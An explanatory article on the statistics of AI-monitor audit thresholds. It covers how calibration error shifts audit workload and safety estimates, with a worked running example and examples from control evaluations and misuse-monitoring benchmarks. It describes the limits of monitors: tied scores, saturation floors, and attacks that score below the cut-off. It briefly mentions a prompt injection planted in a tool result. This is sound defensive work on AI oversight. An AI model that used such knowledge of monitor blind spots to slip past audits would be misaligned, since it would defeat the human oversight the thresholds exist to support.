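# How errors in an audit threshold affect audit workload and estimates of AI safety

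## What an audit threshold decides

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks on their own by calling tools, editing files and running code. Organisations that deploy them usually keep a record of each task, called a trajectory, which contains the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. A monitor, normally another AI model, reads each trajectory and gives it a suspicion score, which is higher the more the trajectory looks like harmful activity. People then audit the trajectories that score above a cut-off, called the audit threshold, and leave the rest unread.

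The audit threshold determines how much honest work auditors have to read and how many attacks escape audit. Whoever sets it has to estimate it, usually from a limited sample of honest trajectories, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different threshold. This error is easy to overlook because the threshold always produces the intended flag rate on the sample used to set it.

### How a trajectory gets its score

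Some monitors score a task while it is still running. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had monitors read about 6,200 transcripts of agent tasks message by message and rate the messages from 1 to 10. A transcript is flagged once any rating reaches the threshold, so in effect its suspicion score is its highest message rating. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that Anthropic runs on conversations with its Claude models. After each response, the model gets a short added instruction to assess the conversation, and its answer includes a priority score for human review.

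The numbers on such a scale mean little by themselves. Berlin (2026) points out in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* that retraining a detector tends to shift its scores, so a cut-off of 0.8 can flag quite a different share of the traffic after an update. An operator can instead try to hold constant the share of honest work that scores above the cut-off.

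### Why people read only a few

In its account of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic describes a first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or under 2%. Reading those at ten minutes each would take about 1.5 million hours, and the company had Claude do the second-stage review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that month, states that people read only about 50 trajectories a week in Anthropic's internal monitoring, after a second automated stage has filtered out false positives.

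Most of what a monitor flags is innocent. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports a review of 610 flagged sessions from the company's internal data. Reviewers confirmed 21 as real detections, judged 561 (92%) to be authorised engineering and security work, and found the remaining 28 unclear. Permission checks, defensive security reviews and troubleshooting involve many of the same steps as an attack, so a monitor tends to give them high scores. Trajectories like these make up the honest tail, which is the honest trajectories with the highest scores. Where attacks are rare, even a small honest tail outnumbers them.

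Audit capacity is the number of audits that reviewers can complete in a given period. It is usually the scarcest resource in auditing, and the threshold has to be set so that it doesn't trigger more audits than reviewers can complete.

### Setting the threshold from honest scores

The operator first collects trajectories that it has good reason to think honest. This is the calibration sample. The monitor scores them, and the operator sorts the scores from highest to lowest and picks a target rate, meaning the share of honest trajectories it is prepared to audit. With $n$ scores and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank $\alpha n$ from the top. (A score exactly at the threshold counts as above it.)

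Two quantities describe what a threshold $\tau$ does. The honest flag rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of honest trajectories above it. The catch rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attack trajectories above it:

$$f(\tau) = P(\text{score} \ge \tau \mid \text{honest}), \qquad c(\tau) = P(\text{score} \ge \tau \mid \text{attack}).$$

Raising the threshold lowers both the catch rate and the honest flag rate. Plotting the catch rate against the honest flag rate at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A monitor that scored at random would follow the diagonal, while a good monitor's curve rises steeply from the left edge. Only the far left of the curve matters for auditing, since few operators could read even a tenth of all honest work.

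Pramod and colleagues write the audit budget as a constraint on honest traffic. They also require the first flag to come while the harm is unfolding. Without that requirement, the problem is to maximise the catch rate $c(\tau)$ subject to $f(\tau) \le \alpha$, where review capacity determines $\alpha$. The catch rate never increases as the threshold rises, so the best threshold is the lowest one that satisfies the constraint.

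An operator could instead aim for a certain precision, the share of flags that turn out to be attacks. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) mainly targets 90% precision. Its alternative is "budgeted alerting", which caps the number of alerts per 10,000 transactions and maximises the catch rate under that cap. The problem with precision, as Pramod and colleagues note, is that it depends on how common attacks are, and they are far more common in a benchmark than in real traffic. A cap on all alerts differs in principle from a cap on alerts for honest traffic, but they argue that the two coincide in deployment, where misuse is rare and nearly everything flagged is honest.

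Operators deliberately set the threshold without using attack scores. Berlin's reasons are that malicious behaviour changes quickly while honest behaviour stays comparatively stable, and that examples of attacks are few and hard to enumerate. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a fraud-detection test for agents that spend money, also fits thresholds on clean data only. It fits one threshold to a combined score, because seven detectors that each flag 10% of clean activity would together send 47% of it to review.

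Sometimes no threshold meets the target. A monitor that rates on a coarse scale produces many tied scores, and if some fraction of honest trajectories gets the top score, every threshold that flags anything flags at least that fraction. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues built gave the top score to about a quarter of honest trajectories in one part of their benchmark, so any threshold that flagged anything there would exceed their 10% budget.

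### What the threshold says about safety

The catch rate can't be inferred from a threshold set this way. A monitor that could not tell attacks from honest work might still have a perfectly accurate 1% threshold, and it would catch 1% of attacks. So someone has to measure the catch rate separately, at a stated honest flag rate. Berlin does this for a credit-card fraud detector, which caught 83% of fraud at a flag rate of 0.1%. On Claude Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues' self-assessment monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which may itself miss conversations that should be flagged.

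In a control evaluation, testers have an agent attempt harmful actions under monitoring and measure the catch rate at a few low honest flag rates (1%, 3% and 5% in *Control OSWorld* (2026)). They can use these catch rates, with stated assumptions about attacks, to compute a safety estimate, which is the probability that a deployment passes without an undetected harmful action. In the simplest case, the agent makes exactly one attempt and auditors recognise any attack they read, so the safety estimate equals the catch rate.

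### Freezing the threshold or freezing the number of audits

In fixed-threshold operation, the operator freezes the threshold and sends everything above it to audit, however much that is. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) does this with warnings about financial securities. It picks a threshold on one set of data to give a target of 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts per security per year, applies it unchanged to new data, and reports the realised number separately because it can differ from the target. Badly set fixed thresholds have been a familiar problem in banking for some time. If the threshold is too high, the bank misses fraud. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) reports that when it is too low, alerts exceed what the system can process and real fraud alerts get dropped,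 with losses that can run well over 30% of capacity during such periods.

In fixed-budget operation, the auditors read a fixed share of live trajectories, chosen by highest score. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) defines its alert budget this way, as the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of transactions by score. The workload is proportional to the volume of traffic. The lowest score selected for audit is in effect a threshold, but it changes with the traffic.

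*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares a fixed threshold with a fixed daily caseload for security alerts. The test used the lowest threshold that kept false positives within ten a day on three environments, then applied it unchanged to seven others. There the recommended system averaged 11 false positives a day and exceeded ten in four of the seven. A simulated team of analysts who review the $k$ highest-scored cases each day can't exceed its planned workload, because it always reviews $k$ cases. Attacks were so common in the test that false positives made up little of the workload, so a limit on them was a poor guide to the total. The environments had about 35 attack cases a day, and the fixed threshold opened about 113 case files a day, of which only 6.6 contained no attack.

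Error in the threshold makes the workload uncertain in fixed-threshold operation and the safety estimate uncertain in fixed-budget operation. Suppose the calibration sample sets the threshold too low, so that 1.5% of honest trajectories exceed it instead of the intended 1%. If the threshold is fixed, auditors have 50% more work than planned, but a catch rate measured at that threshold still holds. If the budget is fixed, auditors read the planned number of trajectories, but the cut-off for live trajectories is higher than the threshold at which evaluators measured the catch rate, so the safety estimate is too favourable.

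### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator has a calibration sample of 1,000 honest trajectories and a target rate of 1%, so it sets the threshold at the 10th-highest score. The deployment produces 100,000 live trajectories a week, of which at most a handful are not honest, so the operator plans 1,000 audits a week.

Honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and attack scores one with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. Live honest trajectories score like those in the calibration sample. Real monitors are rarely this tidy (a 1-to-10 scale cannot be normal, for a start), but the assumption makes every quantity easy to calculate. If the true honest flag rate is $f$, then

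$$\tau = \Phi^{-1}(1 - f), \qquad c = \Phi(3 - \tau),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. At a true flag rate of 1% the threshold is 2.33, and the catch rate is $\Phi(0.67)$, or 75%. A few other points on the same ROC curve:

| True honest flag rate | Threshold | Honest trajectories flagged per week | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 100 | 46% |
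| 0.5% | 2.58 | 500 | 66% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 2% | 2.05 | 2,000 | 83% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 5,000 | 91% |

Auditing 2% instead of 1% doubles the reading and raises the catch rate by 8 percentage points. Going from 2% to 5% raises it by about 8 more points and requires 3,000 more audits a week.

The operator cannot see this table. It has the 10th-highest of 1,000 scores, and the true honest flag rate at that score could easily be half the target or one and a half times it. The calibration sample shows ten flags in a thousand either way. Someone running this deployment therefore has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

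1. Does the deployment freeze the threshold or the number of audits?
2. With 1,000 calibration trajectories, how far from 1% could the true honest flag rate be?
3. If the threshold is frozen, how many audits might a week bring, and what happens to the ones beyond the planned 1,000?
4. If the number of audits is frozen, how far off could the safety estimate be?
5. Should the threshold sit a little higher than the 10th-highest score to protect the auditors from overruns, and how many missed attacks is that worth?
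6. Do live honest trajectories still score the way the calibration sample did?
7. What should the operator tell people who rely on the safety estimate about the uncertainty that remains?

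## How far the true flag rate can be from its target

The operator in the running example can't observe the true honest flag rate, because it covers all honest trajectories, including those the agent hasn't produced yet. But the operator can calculate how much the true rate would vary from one calibration sample to another, and the answer doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution.

### The distribution of the true flag rate

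The calculation assumes that the calibration trajectories are independent draws from the same honest work the monitor will score later. It also assumes that scores are continuous, so no two trajectories tie.

A calibration trajectory's tail share is the share of all honest trajectories that score at least as high as it does. A trajectory with a tail share of 0.03 is in the top 3% of honest trajectories. A randomly drawn honest trajectory has a 3% chance of being in the top 3%, and the same goes for every other percentage, so tail shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 however the scores are distributed.

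The highest score has the smallest tail share, the second-highest score has the second-smallest, and so on down. The threshold is the $k$-th highest score, and the true flag rate $f$ is the tail share of that score. So $f$ is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers. For $f$ to be at most $x$, at least $k$ of the $n$ tail shares have to be at most $x$, and each one is with probability $x$. That gives a binomial sum:

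$$P(f \le x) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} x^{j} (1-x)^{n-j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $x$ makes almost everything cancel, because each term leaves a piece that the next term removes. The density that remains is

$$\frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\; x^{k-1}(1-x)^{n-k},$$

which is the Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its mean and variance are

$$E[f] = \frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[f] = \frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2 (n+2)}.$$

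Yao and Juarez (2026) give a two-line version of this proof in *FARE*, for a system that checks whether an image came from a certified image generator. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015) had already used the result in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* to choose thresholds for medical and other classifiers where one kind of error matters more than the other.

With $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the true flag rate has a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. Its central 90% range runs from about 0.54% to 1.57%. The binomial sum puts the true rate above 1% in about 46% of calibration samples, above 1.5% in about 7%, and above 2% in about 0.5%. The operator has only one sample and can't tell from it whether the true rate is close to the target.

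For small target rates, the standard deviation divided by the mean is close to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the relative error depends almost entirely on how many calibration trajectories lie above the threshold. For example, Yao and Juarez calibrate on 10,000 images. A 0.5% target puts the threshold at the 50th-highest score, and the 95% range for the true rate is 0.37% to 0.65%. A 0.1% target puts it at the 10th-highest, and the range widens to 0.048% to 0.171%, or about half to 1.7 times the target. The running example has a sample a tenth of the size, but its threshold is also at the 10th-highest score, so its 95% range of 0.48% to 1.70% is nearly the same in proportion to its target.

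These ranges cover only random sampling error in calibration for a fixed monitor. A change to the monitor, or live traffic that differs from the calibration sample, adds further error.

### How many honest trajectories a target needs

Berlin turns the same sampling error into a planning rule. At a flag rate of $p$, the 95% half-width of an estimate from $n$ honest cases is about $2\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is close to $2\sqrt{p/n}$ when $p$ is small. Someone who wants the half-width to be at most a fraction $r$ of the target sets $2\sqrt{p/n} = rp$ and solves for the sample size:

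$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $p$ gives $np \approx 4/r^2$, which is easier to remember. A relative precision of 50% takes about 16 calibration trajectories above the threshold, 25% takes 64, and 10% takes 400, whatever the target rate. The running example has ten, so the rule gives a precision of about 63%. (The exact 95% range is lopsided, 52% below the target to 70% above it, so the rule is a rough guide when so few trajectories are above the threshold.)

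A different question is how many honest trajectories it takes to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true flag rate is no higher than the target. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, works this out for factory inspection. The strictest threshold a calibration sample can offer is its own highest score. The true flag rate there exceeds $\alpha$ only if all $n$ calibration scores missed the top $\alpha$ of the distribution, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. Setting this to at most 5% gives

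$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

and for $\alpha = 1\%$ the smallest whole number that satisfies it is 299.

The table gives Berlin's sample sizes for three levels of precision, and next to them the minimum from Deng's formula.

| Target rate | Within ±50% | Within ±25% | Within ±10% | Minimum for a 95%-confidence claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 | 299 |
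| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 1.6 million | 6.4 million | 40 million | 299,572 |

The last column is much smaller because it is the minimum needed to make a one-sided claim, which doesn't require the true rate to be close to the target. An operator with exactly 299 honest trajectories has to put the threshold at the highest score. The true flag rate then averages 1/300, a third of the target. With the running example's score distributions, a flag rate of 0.33% corresponds to a catch rate of about 61%, compared with 75% at a flag rate of 1%.

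If a sample is smaller than the minimum, no threshold chosen from its scores supports the claim. Deng had 150 defect-free images for calibration, and even a threshold at their highest score gave only 78% confidence that the false-alarm rate was at most 1%. The lowest rate that 150 images can support at 95% confidence is 1.98%. The operator in the running example has enough trajectories to support a claim of 1%, but not with the threshold at the 10th-highest score, which gives only 54% confidence.

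### Repeated runs of the same task

The analysis above assumes independent trajectories, and calibration samples often contain fewer of these than their size suggests. Evaluators often run an agent several times on each task because collecting new realistic tasks is harder than rerunning old ones. If they run a file permissions audit ten times, for example, the monitor may well give all ten runs a high score, and the ten then provide little more information than one.

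Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the flags of two runs of the same task, where a flag is 1 if the run scores above the threshold and 0 otherwise. If each flag has variance $v$, the total number of flags over $m$ runs has variance $mv + m(m-1)\rho v$, which equals $mv\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$. The factor in brackets is the design effect. With $T$ tasks, the sample is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Tm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

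independent trajectories. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies this formula to repeated runs of AI coding tasks.

Suppose that the operator's 1,000 trajectories came from 100 tasks run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task. The design effect is then 3.7, so the sample is worth about 270 independent trajectories. That is slightly too few to claim with 95% confidence that the true flag rate is at most 1%, because the highest confidence the sample can support is about 93%. The correlation also nearly doubles the standard deviation of the true flag rate at the 10th-highest score, from 0.31 to about 0.60 percentage points.

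Running the same tasks more times hardly helps. However large $m$ gets, each task counts as at most $1/\rho$ independent trajectories, so these 100 tasks count as at most 333. Reaching 299 would take 21 runs of each task, or 2,100 trajectories, while 299 different tasks would need only one run each.

The correlation has to be estimated from data, and the estimate is itself uncertain. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task, and notes that the precision of the estimate depends on both the number of tasks and the number of runs. An operator also has to compute the correlation from flags, because the correlation between scores can be quite different. If the scores of two runs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, their flags at a 1% threshold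 have a correlation of only about 0.05, and the 1,000 trajectories would be worth about 700 independent ones. But a few tasks that set off the monitor on nearly every run would push the correlation between flags well above 0.3. Ten or so flags are too few to tell these cases apart, so it is hard to be confident in any particular effective sample size.

The cautious option is to count tasks rather than runs. Deng recommends calibrating on whatever unit is independent, such as the production batch when images from the same batch resemble each other. With one run from each of 100 tasks, the lowest upper limit we can put on the true flag rate with 95% confidence is 2.95%. Counting tasks discards any information in the other 900 runs, but it doesn't require an estimate of $\rho$.

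Asking the monitor to score the same trajectory repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Averaging repeated scores can make a trajectory's score less noisy, but it doesn't add trajectories to the calibration sample.

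### Other ways to set the threshold

Setting the threshold at the $k$-th highest score uses only the order of the scores. Methods that also use the distances between scores, or assume something about the shape of the distribution, can give a more precise threshold from the same sample. But if the assumed shape is wrong, it causes model error. Unlike sampling error, model error would remain even with an unlimited sample.

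The table compares four methods on the running example, with 1,000 independent trajectories whose scores really are normal.

| Method | Standard deviation of the true flag rate | Assumption about the shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantile | 0.31 points | None |
| Corrected ranks | 0.31 points | None |
| Fitted normal distribution | 0.16 points | Normal everywhere |
| Extreme-value fit to the top 10% | about 0.25 points | Generalized Pareto above the 90th percentile |

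The empirical quantile is the method used so far, with the threshold at the score of rank $\alpha n$. It has a tiny bias. The $k$-th highest score has an average true flag rate of $k/(n+1)$, a little below the $k/n$ observed on the sample. Berlin instead labels each rank with an approximation to the median of the Beta distribution, due to the statistician James Filliben:

$$\frac{k - 0.3175}{n + 0.365}.$$

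For the 10th-highest of 1,000 this gives 0.97%. The correction is right but makes hardly any practical difference. At a 0.1% target with 50,000 honest cases, Berlin finds that it moves the label by about 0.6% of its value, while sampling error is about ±28%. In a simulation with 50,000 repeated calibration samples, the correction removed the median error but barely changed the average size of the error.

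**Fitting a distribution.** An operator who believes honest scores are normally distributed can estimate their mean and standard deviation and set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. This uses all 1,000 scores to place the threshold, instead of mainly those near the top. The threshold's standard error is $\sqrt{(1 + 2.33^2/2)/1000}$, or 0.061 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the normal density at the threshold (0.027) gives the 0.16 points in the table. The empirical quantile would need nearly four times as many trajectories for the same precision.

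Now suppose that 98% of honest work scores as before, while 2% is security work that scores just like an attack, with a mean of 3. Over all honest trajectories the mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 1.08, so the fitted normal puts the 1% threshold at 2.58. The true honest flag rate at that threshold is 1.8%, and about three quarters of those flags are security work. With a million calibration trajectories, the fitted threshold would still flag almost exactly 1.8% of honest work. At the original sample size, the flag rate from the empirical quantile would still average 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, since the Beta result holds for any continuous distribution. It seems quite likely that agents' highest honest scores come from a few unusual kinds of work, so it is risky to set an audit threshold using a distribution fitted to the bulk of the scores.

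**Fitting only the tail.** Extreme value theory offers a compromise. It says that for a wide class of distributions, the part above a sufficiently high score $u$ looks approximately like a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest looks like. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the operator picks $u$, fits the scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$ of this distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed $u$, and reads off the threshold. If a share $\zeta$ of honest scores is above $u$, the threshold for a target rate $\alpha$ is

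$$\tau = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{\zeta}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right].$$

A negative $\xi$ means that scores have a finite maximum, and a positive one that very high scores thin out slowly.

The method's weak point is choosing how high to set $u$. Lowering $u$ gives more scores to fit but may include some that don't belong to the tail, which increases model error. Raising it leaves fewer scores, which increases sampling error. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026), which uses the method to set classifier thresholds under very strict error limits, notes that a suitable number of tail points is guaranteed to exist in theory but isn't straightforward to choose in practice.

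One way to automate the choice is to fit the distribution at a series of values of $u$ and test the fit at each. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) reviews such tests. A popular stopping rule for them is formally invalid in this setting because the theory behind its error control doesn't apply. In simulations, though, it did fairly well and predicted extreme quantiles better than the methods its developers compared it with. A test can also fail to reject a bad fit because there are few scores above $u$, which is a serious problem for an operator with a few dozen trajectories in the tail.

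*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) gives a recipe for setting a threshold with a 1% target. It fits a curve to the top 2% of calibration scores, but uses the empirical quantile if there are fewer than 30 of those scores or the fit fails. The operator in the running example has only 20, so the recipe would return the 10th-highest score or a value very close to it. Even a valid fit would change the threshold little, because 1% is well inside the top 2%, where the data determine the threshold about as well as the curve does. The paper states that the 1% is a target, not a guaranteed false-positive rate.

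Tail fits are more useful when the target flag rate is too low for the sample. With 1,000 trajectories, the empirical quantile can't go below a flag rate of about 0.1%, while a fitted tail can be extended to any rate. But the sample can't be used to check the fit at those lower rates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) says its tail fit could in principle reach false-alarm rates below one in the sample size, but tests only 1% and 0.1%. Berlin's calibrator extends its curve below the lowest observed rate in a straight line from the last two points, and Berlin advises collecting more honest data rather than relying on that part of the curve. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls a threshold from a tail fit a fitted operating point rather than a certified false-alarm guarantee, and asks for held-out false-alarm rates and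 evidence that the answer is stable when $u$ changes. That seems about right. For a 1% target and a thousand or more honest trajectories, the empirical quantile is hard to improve on, and its error is at least known.

### Tied scores and the saturation floor

Many monitors rate on a scale of 1 to 10, so scores are far from continuous and the Beta result no longer holds exactly. The effect on the true flag rate depends on whether the operator flags trajectories that score exactly at the threshold. Deng's rule does not flag them, and Deng proves that the one-sided claims still hold, because ties can only lower the true flag rate. The rule in the running example does flag them, so ties can push the true rate far above the target. Zhao and colleagues state their bound for a rule that also flags them, with equality when scores are continuous, but the bound can fail when scores are tied. For example,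 if every honest trajectory had the same score, the rule would flag all of them whatever rank the operator chose.

A coarse scoring scale allows few possible flag rates. In one test by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message one whole-number score. A threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of honest trajectories, and a threshold of 10 flagged none. Meeting the 10% budget therefore required a threshold of 10, at which the monitor caught 55% of attacks. Averaging several scores per message gives a finer scale, and Pramod and colleagues averaged five for the models they ran themselves.

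Averaging doesn't help when the monitor consistently gives a trajectory the maximum score. The lowest nonzero flag rate the operator can get is then the share of honest trajectories with that score, which Pramod and colleagues call the saturation floor. In their worst case among the main monitors, 63% of honest trajectories got the maximum score, even with five-score averages. That monitor was judging whole conversations in which the agent had ignored a malicious instruction planted in a tool result. When the same model judged only the agent's own action, it met the 10% budget and caught 99.7% of the attacks. At a 2% budget, though, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on that model had no workable threshold.

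Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks every tie, so the flag rate can go below the floor and the Beta result holds exactly. But chance then decides which of the tied trajectories are audited. If 63% of honest trajectories have the maximum score and the budget is 10%, auditors would read about one in six of the trajectories with that score, so the catch rate couldn't exceed about 16%.

Counting the distinct scores in the calibration sample is a quick first check for faulty scores, which the threshold itself would not reveal. Pramod and colleagues found that one model, run with its default settings, used up its output allowance on reasoning before it gave a score, and their software recorded the lowest score each time this happened. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and the monitor did no better than chance.

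### Held-out tests

Scoring honest trajectories that played no part in setting the threshold gives a direct estimate of the true flag rate. The estimate has its own sampling error. In the running example, 10,000 further honest trajectories would fix the rate to within about 0.2 points. (They would also make a much better calibration sample, so an operator has to decide how many to hold back.)

Berlin's test reaches the lowest rates. It uses a public set of 284,807 credit-card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Berlin trained a logistic-regression detector on 30% of the transactions, set thresholds on a calibration sample of 59,706 honest transactions from the rest, and measured the flag rate on 139,315 other honest transactions. The last column below shows the result of applying the planning rule to the calibration sample.

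| Target rate | Held-out rate | Relative error | 95% spread to expect from the calibration sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% | ±2.5% |
| 1% | 1.023% | 2.2% | ±8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% | ±26% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% | ±82% |

The close match at 0.01% depended heavily on luck. Only about six calibration transactions were above that threshold, so another random split could easily have given a rate half as high or nearly twice as high. Only 13 of the 139,315 held-out transactions scored above the threshold, which gives a 95% interval of 0.0050% to 0.0160%. The test therefore shows that the method works well down to about 0.1%, but below that it mostly shows that low targets need a lot of data.

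Berlin chose logistic regression partly to avoid ties, because the scores of an alternative detector saturated at a flag rate of around 0.1%. The paper also states that 24 calibration transactions shared the maximum score, which would make 0.04% the lowest possible nonzero flag rate. But the same scores can't also have given a flag rate of 0.01% on the calibration sample, so the figures at the bottom of the table deserve some extra caution.

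Deng's tests are closer in size to what many operators would have. The target false-alarm rate was 10%, and the threshold was the ninth-highest score among 150 defect-free images, deliberately stricter than the 15th-highest. The Beta distribution predicts an average true rate of 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points and a 3% chance of exceeding 10%. On the first dataset, with three detectors and three types of image, the held-out rates averaged over three random splits ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%, much as predicted.

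The second dataset, of magnetic tiles, had 786 held-out images per split and showed how far off a single calibration can be. One detector had false-alarm rates of 4.8%, 5.2% and 12.3% (95% interval 10.2% to 14.8%) on three splits, though the 16 images it learned from also changed between splits. A second detector had rates between 6.1% and 9.2%. If each split has a 3% chance of a miss, one miss in six, the 12.3% rate, is unlucky but not remarkable. It could also mean that the images aren't fully independent, since their file names fall into groups and the dataset has no information on whether the groups share a production run.

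The best evidence for agent trajectories comes from Pramod and colleagues, though their calibration sample is the smallest of the three. They set thresholds for a 10% flag rate on 58 honest trajectories and applied them to 525 others, for six monitors on each of two models. With only 58 calibration trajectories, the true flag rate should have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Ten of the twelve held-out rates were between 8% and 11%, and the other two were 1.3% and 13%. Because all twelve thresholds came from the same 58 trajectories, these results are weaker evidence than twelve separate tests would be. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 1.3% rate. Tied scores are a likelier cause, because when many honest trajectories share a score, a small change in the threshold can determine whether all of them are flagged. Pramod and colleagues also repeated the split 500 times.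 The flag rate averaged 10.8% to 10.9%, and they attribute the excess over 10% to ties.

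## From threshold error to audit workload

An operator that freezes its threshold also fixes the true honest flag rate, so its auditors receive the same share of honest trajectories every week. The 1,000 audits a week in the running example are an average over all the calibration samples the operator could have drawn. The threshold from the sample it drew may instead lead to 700 audits a week, or 1,400.

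### Splitting the variance

Suppose that $N$ honest trajectories arrive in a week and that their scores are independent. Given the true flag rate $f$, the number of flags $X$ is binomial, with mean $Nf$ and variance $Nf(1-f)$. But the operator doesn't know $f$, which follows the Beta distribution derived in the previous section. So $X$ depends on two random draws. The calibration sample fixes $f$ once, before launch, and each week's traffic then determines how many trajectories score above the threshold.

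The law of total variance separates the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}[X] = \underbrace{N^2\,\mathrm{Var}[f]}_{\text{threshold error}} + \underbrace{N\,E[f(1-f)]}_{\text{weekly chance}}.$$

The threshold-error term is the variance of the expected count $Nf$ across calibration samples. The weekly-chance term is the binomial variance, averaged over the possible values of $f$. In the running example, with 100,000 trajectories a week and a threshold at the 10th-highest of 1,000 scores, these terms are about 98,700 and 988, which correspond to standard deviations of 314 and 31 audits. Because the variances add, the combined standard deviation is 316, barely more than the 314 from threshold error alone.

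The ratio between the two terms is simple. For a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$,

$$E[f(1-f)] = \frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)(n+2)} = (n+1)\,\mathrm{Var}[f],$$

so threshold error contributes $N/(n+1)$ times as much variance as weekly chance. The target rate has dropped out. If a week's traffic is about the size of the calibration sample, the two matter equally, and if it is 100 times the size, threshold error has 100 times the variance and ten times the standard deviation.

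The table keeps the same calibration sample and changes only the traffic.

| Honest trajectories a week | Planned audits | SD from threshold error | SD from weekly chance | Combined SD, as a share of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 31 | 9.9 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 314 | 31 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 3,142 | 99 | 31% |

Random week-to-week variation in the number of audits grows with the square root of traffic, so it becomes negligible relative to the workload at high traffic. The standard deviation from threshold error grows in proportion to traffic, so it stays at 31% of the planned workload however large the deployment gets. Only more calibration data reduces that percentage. With 10,000 calibration trajectories and the threshold at the 100th-highest score, this standard deviation would fall from 314 audits a week to about 100.

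Threshold error doesn't average out over time either, because the threshold stays fixed and the error has the same sign and size every week. Chance variation in the number of flags is independent from week to week, so over a year the highs and lows mostly cancel. The operator plans 52,000 audits over 52 weeks. Chance variation gives the actual total a standard deviation of about 230, and threshold error gives it one of about 16,300.

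### The chance of an overrun

The auditors have about a 20% chance of getting more than 1,250 flags in a week, over a quarter more than planned. Almost all of this probability comes from the distribution of $f$. The true flag rate exceeds 1.25% if at most nine of the 1,000 calibration trajectories belong to the top 1.25% of honest scores, which has a binomial probability of 20%. Random weekly variation barely changes that figure. If the true rate were exactly 1%, 1,250 flags would be almost eight standard deviations above the mean, and an operator could run the deployment for centuries without seeing such a week.

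The error is about as likely to go the other way, with a roughly 22% chance of fewer than 750 flags. This failure is less noticeable because a short queue doesn't prompt complaints, but the operator is paying for auditors who could have read additional suspicious trajectories.

These probabilities describe what the operator knows before launch, and after one week it knows far more. Suppose the first week brings 1,250 flags. Nearly all of them come from honest work, so the operator can estimate from the count alone that the true rate is about 1.25%, plus or minus 0.07 percentage points. The operator now has, in effect, a calibration sample of 101,000 trajectories. By the ratio above, threshold error and weekly chance variation contribute about equally to its uncertainty about the second week. Each has a standard deviation of about 35 audits, and their combined standard deviation is about 50.

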